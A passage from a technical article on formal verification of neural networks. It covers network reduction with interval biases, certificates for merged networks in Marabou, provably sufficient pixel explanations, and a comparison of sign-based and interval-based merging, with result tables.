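| Disturbance | δ | Sigmoid: neurons left | Sigmoid: verified | ReLU: neurons left | ReLU: verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 13% | 98% | 31% | 92% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 28% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
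| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 59% | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 24% | 69% | 55% | 76% |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 37% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.0001 | 64% | 100% | 56% | 100% |

For the ReLU network, the tolerance hardly changes the number of neurons left. Most of the deleted neurons must therefore be inactive, or nearly inactive, for every permitted input, since deleting an inactive neuron causes no error. Raising the tolerance removes many more neurons from the sigmoid network. In both networks, fewer neurons have narrow ranges when the disturbance is larger.

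Exact removal is also useful by itself. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) presents a preprocessing step that removes always active or inactive ReLU neurons without changing the network's behaviour on the permitted inputs. This step speeds up several verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and VeriNet.

A network reduced with interval biases is valid only for the inputs used to compute the ranges. Ladner and Althoff note that it is also valid for every subset of those inputs, so a verifier that splits the input box can use the same reduced network for every piece. A controller that keeps a drone hovering can also reuse one reduced network for many time steps, as long as the drone's state stays inside the original set.

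### Certificates for merged networks

A verifier can contain bugs. Anyone can check a SAT answer by running the network on the counterexample, but an UNSAT answer is harder to check. A version of Marabou therefore produces a certificate, a record of its proof that a separate program can check. Certificates can become very large because they record every case split.

Elboher and colleagues propose to shorten verification proofs by certifying a merged network. Their certificate combines a proof that the property holds for the merged network with a proof that the merged network encloses the original. To verify the enclosure, a checker compares the two networks layer by layer, confirming that the remaining weights are unchanged and that each interval bias equals weight times range. The checker can use exact arithmetic because it only repeats simple calculations. To save time, the tool produces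 certificates only after an ordinary verification run has returned UNSAT.

Marabou takes networks with fixed biases, so the 2025 paper describes two ways to encode a bias interval. A tool can replace the equation for a neuron's weighted sum with two inequalities, one for each end of the interval. Or it can treat the bias as an extra input with its own range and connect it directly to the neuron.

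The paper's example shows why the intervals are worth checking. The paper prints the output range as [−0.05, 0.45], although its numbers give [−0.25, 0.65], and later uses the printed range as the bias in place of [−0.55, −0.45]. With that bias, the merged output at (1, 1, 1, 1) would lie between 0.65 and 1.15, which excludes the true value of 0.2. The query is whether the output can be negative. The wrong bias gives a lower bound of 0.25, which appears to prove that it cannot. With the correct bias, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.25, which does not settle the question. A checker that recalculated the bias would reject the faulty network.

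Elboher and colleagues describe this as work in progress and report no experiments, so how much shorter the certificates become remains to be measured.

### Provable explanations of a classification

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) uses interval biases to explain why a network assigns an image to a class. A set of pixels is a sufficient explanation if fixing them at their original values guarantees the same class, however the other pixels change within a permitted distance. It is minimal if removing any single pixel makes it insufficient.

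The standard method starts with all the pixels fixed and tries to release them one at a time, which takes one verification query per pixel. Bassan and colleagues start with a network reduced to 10% of its neurons. If the property holds for the reduced network, it holds for the original, and the pixel can be released. If the verifier finds a counterexample that is genuine on the original network, the pixel must stay fixed. Otherwise they increase the share of neurons by 10 percentage points and try again. Queries get harder as more pixels are released, so later queries start from the share that last succeeded instead of going back to 10%.

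The paper proves that this gives the same minimal explanation as the standard method, provided the verifier eventually decides every query. If a query remains undecided even on the full network, the pixel has to stay in the explanation, which may then be larger than necessary.

Each released pixel enlarges the set of permitted inputs. A network reduced for an earlier query may then no longer be valid, so the algorithm builds a new one for each pixel. A network reduced once with all pixels free to vary would be valid for every query, but its wider ranges would make it less precise.

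The tests used 100 images from each of three datasets. The last two rows show the average explanation size when the search stopped at time limits of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, original network | 208 s | 1,838 s | 23,504 s |
| Average time, with merging | 122 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |
| Pixels at time limit, original network | 409 | 449 | 502 |
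| Pixels at time limit, with merging | 204 | 308 | 231 |

Removing neurons saved the most time on traffic signs, where a query took 1.9 seconds on average with 10% of the neurons and 15.7 seconds with 90%. On CIFAR-10, queries took about 0.9 seconds with either 50% or 90% of the neurons. Gradual refinement contributed little there, since a network kept at 90% of its neurons reached 311 pixels within the time limit.

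Bassan and colleagues also tested Anchors and SIS, two methods that judge explanations by sampling. On every dataset, at most 25% of either method's explanations were sufficient. Anchors needed about a second or less per image, so the guarantee adds a great deal of time.

### Signs or intervals

| | Merging by sign | Interval weights | Interval biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons before merging | up to twice the original | same as the original | same as the original |
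| What one merged network bounds | one output, from above | every output, on both sides | every output, on both sides |
| Valid for | all inputs that meet the merge conditions | all inputs | the inputs used for the ranges |
| Verifier required | any verifier for ordinary networks | one that handles interval weights | one that handles interval biases or extra inputs |

Merging by sign suits a query about one output over a large set of inputs, because the merged neuron's value still varies with the input and the result doesn't depend on narrow ranges. Interval biases suit small disturbances, where many neurons barely change, and classifiers with several outputs, because the same reduced network works for every output. Freezing neurons as well as merging them loses part of the advantage of using signs, because a frozen value, like an interval bias, is valid only for the permitted inputs.

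The need for a special verifier is a small obstacle for interval biases, which can be treated as extra inputs, but a larger one for interval weights, because they multiply a neuron's value. Each extra input still adds work for verifiers that split the input box, because it adds a dimension to split.

A tool can also combine signs with interval biases and avoid splitting. To compute an upper bound on the output, it can replace a neuron's bias interval with the top end if the weight rule labels the neuron as increasing, or with the bottom end if the rule labels it as decreasing. This does not loosen the bound, and only neurons without a sign keep their intervals.
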